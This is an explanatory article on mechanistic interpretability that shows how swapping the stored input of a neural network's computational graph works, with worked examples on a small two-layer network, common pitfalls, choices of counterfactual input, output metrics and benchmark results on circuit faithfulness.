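# Swapping the input of a neural network's computational graph to study how the network works

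## Neural networks as graphs with a stored input

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of machine learning research that tries to explain how the operations inside a trained neural network turn its input into its output. Many of its experiments are interventions, in which a researcher changes something in the network's computation and compares the new output with the old one. Swapping the input of the network's computational graph is one such intervention. The researcher writes out the network's computation on one input as a graph in which the input is a stored value, then replaces that value with a different one and evaluates the graph again.

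Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, developed the explicit form of the method in 2022 and 2023. It built a software library for manipulating neural networks, and computational graphs more generally, so that its staff could specify complicated intervention experiments quickly. This work produced two techniques, causal scrubbing and path patching. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) gives a practical motive for the research. Nobody can currently guarantee that a deep network will behave well on inputs unlike its training data, and a simpler account of the network's mechanism, if it is accurate enough, might help researchers find the inputs on which the network fails.

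### From a forward pass to a graph

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple operations, mostly multiplications and additions, with some nonlinear functions in between. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed afterward. A forward pass evaluates the function once, running the operations in sequence to compute an output from an input. The intermediate results are called activations. Unlike the weights, they generally depend on the input.

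A computational graph represents a network's computation as a directed graph without loops. Its nodes are operations or stored values, and its edges carry results from one node to the next. Because there are no loops, the nodes can always be evaluated in an order where each node runs after all the nodes that feed it. Stored values are nodes with no incoming edges. They include the weights, and also the input once someone has written it into the graph.

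Papers use different conventions to describe the same arithmetic as a graph. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat functions as nodes and values as edges, which is close to the usage here, while *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) treats activations as nodes and computations as edges.

A more consequential choice is how finely to divide the computation. A researcher can make a large component one node, split it into individual neurons, or give every position in a text its own node. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, list this choice as a separate step in the workflow of earlier interpretability studies, after choosing a behaviour to study and before any intervention. They point out that more than one graph can be faithful to what the network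 computes. The choice of graph limits what the researcher can later claim. In Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' examples, a researcher has to divide a layer into its parts to claim that only some of them matter, and has to divide the stored input into words to claim that only some of the words matter.

### The parts of a transformer

Most experiments in this literature use transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes how the model first maps each token and its position to an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length, which a series of layers then updates. The running list at each position is called the residual stream. Each layer contains several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron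 (MLP). Each of these takes the stream as input, usually after a rescaling step called layer normalisation, and adds its output back into the stream.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head calculates how much to draw from that position and each earlier one, then adds a mixture in those proportions to the stream. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It expands the stream into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) uses this separation to analyse a small transformer. Information moves between tokens only in the attention layer, so everything after that layer involves only the final token.

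After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix to get a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. This step is called unembedding. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities, with a higher logit giving a higher probability. The model predicts the next token from the logits at the last position, which is the only position with access to the whole text because attention runs only backwards. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives this as its reason for looking at the last position in Gaperon, a language model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position.

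The loss measures how bad a prediction was. For language models it is normally the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of one hundredth gives about 4.6. The loss does not depend on how the model spread the remaining probability over the wrong tokens. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues sometimes include the loss in the computational graph. The graph's output is then a single number, and the graph stores the correct token as another value, separate from the input.

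The residual stream at any point is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier components have added, so a component's output can reach any later component directly, however many layers lie between them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) derives the usual graph of a transformer from this fact, with an edge between two components whenever the output of one can contribute to the input of the other. The program itself has no such separate connections because it only keeps a running total. Conmy and colleagues' graph of GPT-2 Small, a language model with only 144 attention heads that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 32,000 edges.

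### Two things called a circuit

The word "circuit" has two meanings in this field, and an account of input swaps needs both.

An expression circuit is a data object that represents a network's entire computation as a graph, with the weights and input stored inside it. A program can evaluate, copy, or edit it. If it is built without mistakes, its output is exactly the network's output on the stored input. An expression circuit doesn't identify which operations are important. For a language model, it may contain billions of weights, and someone can have all of them without understanding what they do.

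An explanatory circuit is a subset of a network's graph that somebody claims is responsible for a particular behaviour. This is the more common meaning of "circuit" in published papers, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses it too, defining a circuit as a sparse subgraph of this kind. For example, GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number larger than 17. Researchers first traced this behaviour by hand to a small set of components. Some early components respond to the "17", and later ones raise the logits of larger numbers. Conmy and colleagues then ran an automatic search over the graph of GPT-2 Small. The search kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which the earlier researchers had already found.

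Such a claim can be wrong. The search might have removed an edge that matters or kept one that doesn't, and nobody can tell from the list of 68 edges alone. Researchers often test an explanatory circuit by swapping the input of an expression circuit. If the explanatory circuit is right, the thousands of edges outside it should be irrelevant to the behaviour, so the output should hardly change when those edges carry results from another input. Researchers can also swap the stored input without having an explanation to test, just to see what happens.

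In tools released in 2025, "circuit" has a narrower meaning. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that finds the features (interpretable patterns of activation) that caused a given output and connects them into a directed graph, which it calls a circuit. *Circuit Tracing*, from the AI company Anthropic, likewise produces graphs of a model's computation on chosen prompts, using a replacement model in which more interpretable components stand in for the MLP layers. These graphs are also explanatory circuits, but each describes the model's computation on one particular input. The terms "QK circuit" and "OV circuit", used for instance in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), refer to the two halves of an attention head. The QK circuit determines which positions the head draws from, and the OV circuit determines what it carries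 over.

### A function and a filled-in expression

Papers normally define a language model as a function. For example, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* defines the model as a map M from the set of token sequences to the set of possible outputs. Such a function accepts any token sequence, but has no value until someone supplies one.

An expression circuit, by contrast, already has its argument filled in. School algebra has the same distinction. The function h(x) = 2x + 1 has no value by itself, while the expression 2 · 5 + 1 has the value 11. The 5 is the input, and the 2 and the 1 belong to the definition of h, but the form of the expression doesn't show this, so a person who wants to change the input has to know which number it is. They can then get h(7) by replacing the 5 with a 7, which creates a second expression alongside the first.

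Graph-building software often works with graphs whose input has not been filled in. The documentation page *Symbol* for Modular's graph library describes an object that can represent a graph's argument inside the graph's body. This object is a placeholder, so the graph remains a function, whereas an expression circuit has a concrete value in place of the placeholder.

Other interpretability tools leave the input unchanged and intervene in the forward pass. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) introduces NNsight, which lets a researcher write code that alters activations while the model runs. NNsight also builds a graph, but its graph consists of the researcher's interventions on the model's computation, whereas in an expression circuit the researcher edits the computation itself.

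### A network small enough to work by hand

The running example comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. It is a network with two layers, f0 and f1, and with skip connections, which carry a value around a layer unchanged and add it to whatever the layer produces:

A(x) = f0(x) + x

G(x) = f1(A(x)) + A(x)

The paper leaves f0 and f1 unspecified. As an example, let f0(x) = 2x and f1(a) = a².

The graph begins at the input node, which stores x. One edge goes from this node to f0, and another goes directly to an addition node, A, which adds x to the result of f0. From A, one edge goes to f1 and another goes directly to a final addition node, Y, which adds the value at A to the result of f1. The value at Y is the output G(x). The 2 inside f0 acts as a weight, and in a fully written-out graph it would have its own node, with an edge to a multiplication node.

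With 1 stored in the input node, the evaluation runs as follows.

| Node | Takes in | Operation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input node | nothing | stores x | 1 |
| f0 | input node | doubles | 2 |
| A | f0 and input node | adds | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| f1 | A | squares | 9 |
| Y | f1 and A | adds | 9 + 3 = 12 |

So A = 3 and G = 12 at x = 1. The graph resembles a transformer. The value passing through A corresponds to the residual stream between two layers, and f0 and f1 correspond to components that take in the stream and add to it. Four routes lead from the input node to Y, since a route can pass through or skip each of f0 and f1.

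Node A receives 2 through f0 and 1 through the skip connection, and f1 squares their sum to give 9. Squaring 2 and 1 separately gives 4 and 1, which add up to only 5. The remaining 4 comes from the interaction between the two inputs. Real networks also contain many nonlinear operations, so a researcher generally cannot calculate each route's contribution separately and expect the contributions to add up to the output.

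The small network computes G(x) = 9x² + 3x. A different network could compute the same formula by squaring x and multiplying the square by 9, separately multiplying x by 3, and adding the two results. The two networks would agree at every x, so comparing their outputs could never tell them apart. But the second network has no node like A, whose value the original both squares and passes on to the output.

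With a stored input, an experimenter can also let the new value reach the output along some routes while keeping the old value on the others. How much can anyone learn about the inside of a network by changing only the input stored in its graph?

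## Replacing an input node step by step

To swap an input, a researcher selects the input node of an expression circuit and has a program build a second graph, called the variant circuit, with a new value in that node's place. The variant circuit has the same weights and the same operations in the same arrangement. The first graph stays unchanged, so the researcher can evaluate both and compare the results.

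A program can do this with a short rule. Call the input node u and the new value x′. Every node n of the original graph gets a counterpart n′ in the variant:

- If n is u, then n′ is a new node that stores x′.
- If no route leads from u to n, then n′ is n itself, and the two graphs share it.
- In every other case, n′ is a new node with the same operation as n, and its incoming edges come from the counterparts of the nodes that feed n.

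The last case includes nodes whose operation has not changed. They still need rebuilding, because an edge from an old node would bring in an old value.

### The small network with a new input

This example replaces the stored 1 with a 2 in the small network, where f0 doubles its input and f1 squares its input. The weight inside f0 has its own row in the table.

| Node | Value in the original | Value in the variant | Node in the variant |
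|---|---|---|---|
| Input node | 1 | 2 | new |
| Weight inside f0 | 2 | 2 | shared |
| f0 | 2 | 4 | new |
| A | 3 | 6 | new |
| f1 | 9 | 36 | new |
| Y | 12 | 42 | new |

The output changes from 12 to 42, which matches the formula 9x² + 3x at x = 2 (36 + 6 = 42). Five of the six nodes are new. The two graphs share only the weight, because no path leads to it from the input node.

In the variant, the input node and the weight both store the number 2. Replacing every stored 2 with a 1 to restore the original would also change the weight. Then f0 would give 1, A would give 2, and the output would be 6 instead of 12. A program therefore has to identify the input by its place in the graph, not by its value. A language model's tokens look nothing like its weights, but the same tokens can appear in the graph twice, as the input and as the correct answers.

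Node A feeds both f1 and Y, so a program that works back from the output reaches it twice. The program has to save A's counterpart the first time and reuse it the second. Otherwise, it builds A twice and the input node four times, once for each route to the output. The result is still 42, but the number of copies of the input node doubles with every layer that has a skip connection. GPT-2 Small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, so even a graph with only one node per layer would have 2²⁴, or about 17 million, copies of its input node. Researchers sometimes make separate copies on purpose to feed different inputs to different routes, but swapping the whole input requires only one copy.

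Sharing matters more in a real network, because the weights take up most of the memory. *Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* (2024), a tutorial for the open-source library Penzai, uses a language model with about 7 billion weights and requires an accelerator with at least 24 gigabytes of memory. Each weight takes two bytes, so one copy of the model takes about 14 gigabytes, and two separate copies would not fit in 24. Penzai therefore lets an altered copy share the original's memory for every unaltered part.

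The two graphs can safely share parts only if nothing overwrites those parts. If a program changed a shared weight in place, both graphs would change, and the researcher would have no original to compare against. Substitution avoids this by creating a new node wherever the graphs differ.

### What still has to be computed

An input swap shows what a network does on another input without retraining, because the swap doesn't change the weights. The researcher also doesn't need to rerun the network on the original input if they saved its output from the first run, which is 12 in the example. To compare the values at node A as well, they need to have saved the original value there, which is 3.

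Building the variant only produces a description of a calculation, and the 42 appears when a program carries the calculation out. After a whole-input swap, the program has to recompute everything that depends on the input, which in a neural network is nearly everything except the weights. This takes about as much computation as an ordinary forward pass on the new input and gives the same result. In this example, calling the function G on 2 also gives 42.

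Swapping the whole input gives no information beyond what a researcher could get by running the model normally on the new input, but it is still useful as a baseline. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compute the difference between a network's outputs on the reference input and on the counterfactual input, average it over many pairs, and compare smaller interventions against this average total effect. The explicit graph becomes useful when the new value should reach only some parts of the network.

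Some results carry over from the original graph to the variant, including those that depend only on weights. In a simple attention head, for example, two weight matrices together determine how strongly one position attends to another. If the researcher rewrites the graph to multiply these matrices together first, their product is the same for every input, so both graphs can use it.

Swapping only one token lets the program reuse more values. Attention runs only backwards, so the change cannot affect values at earlier positions. In one set of experiments, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used texts of 300 tokens. If a researcher changed only the 290th token, the first 289 positions would keep all their values, and the program would have to recompute only the remaining 11. To reuse the earlier values, the researcher has to split both the stored text and the layers by position in the graph. If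 the graph instead stores the whole text in one input node and represents each layer as one operation on all positions, every layer depends on that node and the rule rebuilds them all.

A program can also save work within a single variant. When a graph has several copies of the input node, the same term can occur more than once, such as f0(x_c), where x_c is the counterfactual input. The software that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used computes such a term once and stores the result. This works because they put the same counterfactual input into every copy that receives one. With two different counterfactual inputs, f0 would have to run on each.

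These savings in computation matter because a study usually needs many variants. Testing each of the roughly 32,000 edges in the graph of GPT-2 Small separately takes about 32,000 evaluations for a single pair of inputs. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding and evaluating explanatory circuits, describes a substitute called attribution patching that needs less computation. It estimates the effect of every edge from one forward pass and one backward pass. The backward pass, which is also used in training, calculates how steeply the output changes with each value in the network.

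The basic estimate multiplies a slope by a change. In the small network, the edge from A to f1 carries 3 when the input is 1, and the slope of a² at a = 3 is 6. With 2 as the input, the edge would carry 6, a change of 3, so the estimated effect is 6 · 3 = 18. The true effect is 36 − 9 = 27. The estimate is exact where the network is linear between the two values, and gets worse the more the slope changes between them. Averaging the slopes at several points between the two inputs, which *CircuitKIT* also mentions, reduces this error but requires more passes.

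### Constants left over from the old input

The substitution rule follows edges, so it misses any dependence the graph does not record. This is a practical problem because graphs built around one input often contain constants derived from that input.

Suppose that an earlier simplification of the small network replaced f0 with the constant 2, its value at x = 1. The original input, x = 1, still gives 12. After the swap to x = 2, node A adds 2 and 2 to get 4, f1 gives 16, and the output is 20. The program raises no error, but the original network does not produce 20 on either input. The result is what the network would output if the new input reached A through the skip connection while f0 still received the old one. A researcher might want to compute that on purpose, but it is the wrong number for someone who wants the network's output on x = 2.

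The result would be more misleading if the simplification had stored A itself as the constant 3. The output would then stay at 12 whatever the input node contained, and the experiment would seem to show that the network ignores its input.

Such constants can get into a graph automatically. Many programs simplify expressions by computing the constant parts in advance, and in an expression circuit every stored value is a constant, including the input. A simplifier that doesn't treat the input node as special could reduce the entire graph to the number 12. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues rule this out by requiring their rewrites to preserve the network's behaviour on all inputs. Some methods deliberately freeze attention patterns or error terms at their values on the reference input, so their graphs carry the same risk.

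For a language model, the first thing to check is the length of the text in tokens, because replacing one word with another can change it. In an example from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the tokeniser splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". Replacing it with a name that the tokeniser keeps whole would shorten the text by two tokens and move everything after the name two positions earlier. Often the mismatch stops the program, because the graph contains tables sized for the old text. But if the graph stores the position of the last token as a number, say 12, and the new text has 14 tokens, the program will report a prediction from before the end of the text as the answer.

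It helps to choose texts for which this cannot happen. Penzai's tutorial gives its model 20 random digits and then repeats them. The model's tokeniser turns each digit into one token, so any other string of 20 digits, written twice, would fit the same graph.

The attention mask, which marks the positions that each position may draw on, needs a similar check. The part that stops positions from drawing on later ones depends only on the length. Programs that process texts of different lengths together also pad the shorter ones, and the mask hides the padding tokens. If a researcher swaps in a longer text but keeps the mask of a shorter one, the mask hides real words at the end, and the evaluation goes ahead without them.

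Position embeddings are easier to handle. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues leave positions out of their account of which paths matter, because the embedding for a given position does not change when an intervention swaps the tokens. This reasoning holds as long as the new text lines up with the old one. A longer text needs embeddings for the extra positions, which are missing from a graph that stores only the original ones.

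When the input is swapped, the correct token inside a loss node usually has to keep its old value. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues always keep the label that belongs to the reference input. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is", and gives "Rome" the same probability after "The capital of Italy is". The loss on the first sentence is about 0.11. If "France" is swapped for "Italy" while the label stays "Paris", and the model then gives "Paris" a probability of 0.001, the loss rises to about 6.9, so the swap clearly mattered. If the label also changes to "Rome", the loss is 0.11 again, and the difference is zero even though the prediction has changed.

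When a program derives the labels from the text, replacing the input can easily change the labels by accident. Penzai's tutorial, for instance, gets the correct next tokens by shifting its list of input tokens by one place, so replacing that list and rerunning the code would also produce new labels. The new labels are appropriate for measuring how well the model predicts the new text, but measuring how much the swap disturbed the old prediction requires the original labels.

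A whole-input swap offers a good way to catch leftover constants because the right answer is available independently. The variant's output should match the ordinary network's output on the new input, apart from small rounding differences. Comparing 20 with 42 exposes the mistake at once. Swapping the input for itself would not, since the leftover constant is correct for x = 1 and the graph would return 12 as expected. For partial swaps the ordinary network supplies no answer to compare with, so it makes sense to check the graph with a few whole-input swaps first. (If the graph includes a loss node, the check has to use the network's prediction, before the label comes in.)

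### Software for editing a model's structure

Redwood Research has claimed that its library makes possible experiments that would be "quite error-prone and painful with other tools". The claim comes from a page about its month-long research programme in the winter of 2022–23, and the page gives no measured comparison with another tool. The claim is plausible because an experiment that mixes values from two inputs in many places requires keeping track of which value goes where, and an edited graph records this explicitly.

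Redwood's library is a Python package called rust_circuit. Its entries for versions 0.2.64 and 0.4.3 on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, have no project description. They don't show how the package represents a graph, or whether it is the open-source framework that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues released with their paper or a layer beneath that framework.

Penzai has much fuller documentation. Its main tool for changing a model, pz.select, finds parts of a structure and makes a copy with those parts changed. The tutorial introduces it with a list containing three numbers and the text "Hello ". A single command selects all the text in the list and appends "World!" to it, which produces a new list and leaves the original unchanged.

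The same tool works on a language model because Penzai represents the model as a nested structure of layers that specifies every step of the computation. A user can select all attention layers, pick one by number, select the step in that layer that turns attention scores into proportions, and insert a new layer after that step. In the tutorial, the new layer displays whatever value passes through it, so running the altered copy prints the attention proportions. The original model still prints nothing when run.

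Unlike an expression circuit, a Penzai model does not store its input. The user supplies the tokens when calling the model, so swapping the whole input requires no editing, only a second call with different tokens. The editing tool is for changing the computation between input and output.

A user can still make mistakes with this method. If they pick the wrong number, they get a different attention layer of the same kind, and the model still runs normally. Another problem can arise because Penzai layers can't be altered in place, except that they can hold variables whose contents change while the model runs, for example to save an intermediate value. If a user inserts one such layer in many places with the ordinary insertion command, all the copies refer to the same variable, and each overwrites what the previous one saved. The tutorial avoids this with a different command that creates a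 new variable for each place.

### Intercepting values during a run

Most interpretability libraries, including NNsight, change values while the model runs. In the basic procedure Conmy and colleagues describe, a researcher overwrites the value at a node or an edge, runs a forward pass, and compares the output with the original model's. The replacement is usually a value the library saved during an earlier run on another input.

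To replace the output of f1 in the small network, a researcher first runs the network on 2 and saves f1's output, 36. The researcher then runs the network on 1. A is 3 as usual, but when f1 produces 9, the library replaces it with 36, so the network outputs 36 + 3 = 39. With an expression circuit, the researcher would instead build a graph in which f1 takes its input from a copy of A computed on 2, while Y still uses the original A, computed on 1. This graph also outputs 39. The two approaches perform the same arithmetic, so if their results differ, one of them contains a mistake.

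Published descriptions of this kind of experiment use both forms. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) describes path patching in terms of inputs. The researcher specifies new input tokens and a path of components through which they reach the logits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the experiment in terms of intercepted values. The researcher replaces the value one edge carries, and the edge's effect is the original run's score minus the altered run's score. If the score is the output itself, the effect of the edge from A to f1 is 12 − 39 = −27.

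In an interception library, edges are harder to work with than nodes. If the researcher overwrites node A with 6, the value it has on the input 2, then both f1 and Y receive the 6, and the output is 42. To get 39, the library has to give f1 a 6 and Y a 3. This is awkward in a transformer, because its code keeps only the running total in the residual stream. The library has to subtract one component's old contribution from the total and add the new one for a single recipient, while leaving the total unchanged for every other recipient.

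Specialised software can replace edge values efficiently. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) introduces AutoCircuit, a library that does this in models built with TransformerLens, a popular interpretability package. Its developers ran Conmy and colleagues' automatic search on a two-layer model with half a million parameters, using both AutoCircuit and the search's official code. AutoCircuit was considerably faster, and unlike the official code's, its running time did not vary greatly with the number of edges involved. The test model was roughly 250 times smaller than GPT-2 Small, so the result doesn't show how large the advantage would be on a model of practical size. It does show that interception can handle edges without becoming slow, which weakens the speed argument for using an explicit graph.

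Interception lets the researcher use the model's existing code. That code normally recomputes the mask and the positions for each new text, so leftover constants seldom cause trouble when the whole input is swapped. However, a value saved from a text of a different length may belong to the wrong word, and an overwrite instruction left attached to the model after the experiment can alter the next run. Interventions cannot carry over in this way if the user works with a graph and never modifies it in place, but somebody has to translate the model into a graph first, and mistakes in the translation affect every variant built from it.

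## Choosing the new input and comparing the outputs

An input swap measures the effect of whatever differs between two inputs. If the reference input is "The capital of France is" and the counterfactual input is "The capital of Italy is", a change in the output means the prediction depends on which country the sentence names. This swap doesn't test whether the prediction depends on the word "capital", because both sentences contain it. So the researcher first has to decide what should differ between the inputs, and then how to measure the change in the output.

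### Five kinds of counterfactual input

The usual choices of new input differ in how much of the original input they preserve and in how closely they resemble the network's training data.

| New input | What stays fixed | What varies | Familiar from training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other half of a minimal pair | everything except one fact | that fact | usually |
| Random input from the same data | length and general style | nearly all the content | yes |
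| Corrupted input | the parts left alone | the parts altered | depends on the corruption |
| Mean input | whatever all the inputs share | whatever sets this input apart | almost never |
| Zero input | length and positions | all the content | no |

Minimal pairs give the most specific answers. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) uses three datasets of such pairs. In one, the prompt instructs the model to return either the first or the last letter of a keyword. The two prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens and differ only in the instruction, which changes the correct answer. If the model's answer also changes, the instruction must be the cause.

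The new input can be drawn at random from the same data, which it will differ from the original in almost every way. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call this resampling. It measures how much the output depends on the text as a whole, but does not show which part of the text matters. Random inputs are more useful for testing a claim that some part of a network is unimportant, because such a claim should hold whatever that part receives.

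A corrupted input is a version of the reference input that the researcher has deliberately damaged. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the damage should remove the relevant information and leave the rest of the prompt as similar as possible. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a copying task. Each text has five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again. The model should predict the target, because the target followed those five words the first time. The corrupted version replaces the second appearance of the five words with other random words. This removes the repetition but leaves 16 of the 21 positions unchanged.

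Another way to corrupt an input is to add random noise to the embeddings of the important tokens. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tests this on sentences that the model should complete with a particular name. Noise on one token lowered the average probability of the correct name from 0.481 to 0.129 over 500 prompts. This drop is hard to interpret, since the model may have failed because it lost the information in that token or because the later layers received an embedding unlike any real token's. Replacing the token with another real one avoids the second possibility. It also lets the researcher use each pair of prompts in both directions, since both are normal text.

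Using noise, a mean input, or a zero input with a language model requires a change to the graph. The model's input node stores token numbers, which are only labels. The average of tokens 500 and 502, for example, is token 501, which may be an unrelated word. The researcher therefore has to treat the embeddings as the stored input, and add noise to them, average them, or set them to zero.

The mean input can also mislead because a nonlinear network's output on the mean input generally differs from the mean of its outputs. Suppose the small network's data consists of the inputs 1 and 3, for which it outputs 12 and 90. The mean input is 2, for which the network outputs 42, but the mean of the two outputs is 51. The zero input gives an output of 0, which looks like a natural baseline only because this network adds no constants.

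### Exchanging names in a sentence

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which is used to test interpretability methods, includes a much-studied task called indirect object identification. One sentence in this task begins with Nick and John spending some time at a car dealership, then breaks off after "Nick offered a nail to". The correct next word is "John", because Nick is making the offer. The benchmark has eight altered versions of each sentence.

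These versions can help distinguish between rules that a model might follow. A model would answer "John" for the original sentence if it chose the name that occurs only once, chose the second name in the sentence, or preferred "John" to other names. The table shows what each of these three rules predicts for the original and five of the altered versions.

| First two names | Person making the offer | Name that occurs once | Second name | Always "John" |
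|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick and John | Nick | John | John | John |
| John and Nick | Nick | John | Nick | John |
| Nick and John | John | Nick | John | John |
| John and Nick | John | Nick | Nick | John |
| Max and Fred | Max | Fred | Fred | John |
| Nick and John | Bob | no single answer | John | John |

Exchanging Nick and John throughout the sentence, as in the fourth row, changes only the names. The first-named person still makes the offer, but the correct answer becomes "Nick". This swap reveals whether a model always prefers "John", but it can't distinguish between the other two rules, because both predict "Nick".

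The researcher isolates name order by swapping the names in only the first clause (second row). The correct answer is still "John", but a model that outputs the second name will output "Nick". Changing only the person making the offer (third row) also separates these two rules, but it changes the correct answer and keeps the name order the same.

The last row tests whether the repeated name matters. With Bob making the offer, neither Nick nor John occurs twice, so the sentence has no correct answer. If the model's preference for John disappears, that preference depended on the repetition of "Nick", though the result could also partly reflect the addition of a new name, Bob. Mueller and colleagues point out that the choice of replacement changes the task. If the replacement is a random name, the task becomes choosing the correct name over a random one, rather than simply producing the correct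 name.

All the names in the benchmark are single tokens for every model it tests, so these exchanges don't shift the rest of the sentence.

### Measuring the change in the output

Because the output is a long list of logits, the researcher usually reduces the comparison to a single number. The choice of metric determines which changes in the logits the comparison captures.

The logit difference is the logit of one answer minus the logit of another, here "John" minus "Nick". It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a difference of 2.08 means that the model assigns "John" eight times the probability of "Nick". The logits of other tokens don't affect this difference.

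The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence covers all the tokens. For each token with probability p on the reference input and q on the counterfactual input, the researcher calculates p · ln(p/q) and adds up the results. The sum is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Swapping the distributions generally changes the value, so the researcher has to state their order.

The third common measure is the change in loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct token for the reference input. The next table compares the three measures on an invented model with a vocabulary of three names. "John" is the correct answer, and the divergence is measured from the original output.

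| | Original | Swap 1 | Swap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of John | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Probability of Nick | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Probability of Bob | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Logit difference, John minus Nick | 2.08 | 2.08 | 1.44 |
| Loss | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

In swap 1, Bob becomes the most likely answer, but the logit difference stays the same because the probabilities of John and Nick both halve. In swap 2, the loss stays the same, but John becomes less likely relative to Nick. KL divergence reflects both changes but doesn't show which answer became more likely. A researcher who wants to know why the model predicts John rather than Nick might still reasonably prefer the logit difference, because it leaves out changes unrelated to that choice.

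*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that comparing probabilities directly exaggerates some effects and hides others. If only two answers are possible, raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 raises the probability of the favoured answer from 0.50 to 0.88, but an equal increase from 4 to 6 raises the probability only from 0.982 to 0.998. The paper recommends using several measures, including at least one that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits, and testing a range of counterfactual prompts.

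### Averaging over many pairs

A single pair might be unusual, so researchers normally average over many. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define the average total effect as

E[d(G(x_r), G(x_c))]

G is the network, x_r is the reference input, x_c is the counterfactual input, and d measures how dissimilar two outputs are. E is the average over a chosen distribution of input pairs. In the small network, with the absolute difference as d, replacing 1 with 2 changes the output from 12 to 42, an effect of 30. Replacing 1 with 0 changes the output to 0, an effect of 12. If these two pairs are equally common, the average total effect is 21.

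The result depends on the chosen pairs as well as the network. Using only the first pair would give 30 for the same network. When inputs are swapped along only some paths, the corresponding quantity is the average unexplained effect.

The absolute value in d keeps increases and decreases in loss from canceling out. Suppose a model has a loss of 2 on each of two inputs. After a swap, the loss on the first rises to 3, a change of +1, and the loss on the second falls to 1, a change of −1. The average loss is still 2 and the average signed change is zero, but the average absolute change is 1. A researcher who compares only average losses will miss the effect, because the difference between them equals the average signed change.

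Positive and negative effects cancel in a signed average, which is sometimes useful. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a study of how a model answers "Which animal is bigger?" for a pair of animals. The model may also favour the animal whose name is more common in text, a bias the researcher doesn't want to study. If the dataset also includes the question "Which animal is smaller?", this bias helps on one question and hurts on the other. Its effects then cancel in the signed average, leaving the effect of the model's information about animals. However, the signed average would also hide any other mechanism that helps on half the questions and hurts on the rest. The researcher can check for this by also reporting the average of the absolute values.

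### Benchmarks that fix the pairs

If two research groups use different counterfactual inputs, they can get different results even if neither method is better. Mueller and colleagues therefore assign every example in their benchmark a fixed set of counterfactual inputs. The benchmark covers four tasks: indirect object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. It includes four language models, ranging in size from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, which has about 8 billion weights. It also includes a fifth model that the researchers trained to contain a particular circuit, so the correct circuit is known.

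Counterfactual inputs for arithmetic can target specific properties of the original. For "The sum of 27 and 64 is", one version uses two random numbers instead. Another changes only the last digit of 27, and a third changes whether the last digits add up to more than nine, and so whether there is a 1 to carry.

A seemingly harmless change to the input can also make the task much harder. Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a small model, answered all the original colour questions correctly. When random letters replaced the labels A to D, its accuracy fell to 52%, although the colours and their order stayed the same. If researchers swap between these inputs, they are comparing a task the model can do with one it often fails, so they should test the model on both inputs first.

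In one part of the benchmark, competing methods search for explanatory circuits. The evaluation keeps the reference input's values inside a circuit and uses the counterfactual input's values everywhere else. It then calculates the circuit's faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

The measure m is the logit difference. N is the whole network, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the empty circuit, which is in effect the network with its whole input swapped. If the logit difference is 4 for the network, −2 for the empty circuit, and 2.5 for the circuit, then f = (2.5 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.75. The benchmark measures f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them. A method's circuit-model distance is the average distance of f from 1 across these sizes, and lower is better.

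The benchmark also compares ways of choosing the replacement values during the search. The table shows results for edge attribution patching, which uses slopes to estimate each edge's effect. The last column scores how well the search ranked the edges of the known circuit (higher is better).

| Replacement values used in the search | Distance, GPT-2 Small on names | Distance, Qwen-2.5 on names | Score on the known circuit |
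|---|---|---|---|
| From the counterfactual input | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Mean over the dataset | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Constants optimised for the task | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| None (random edges) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

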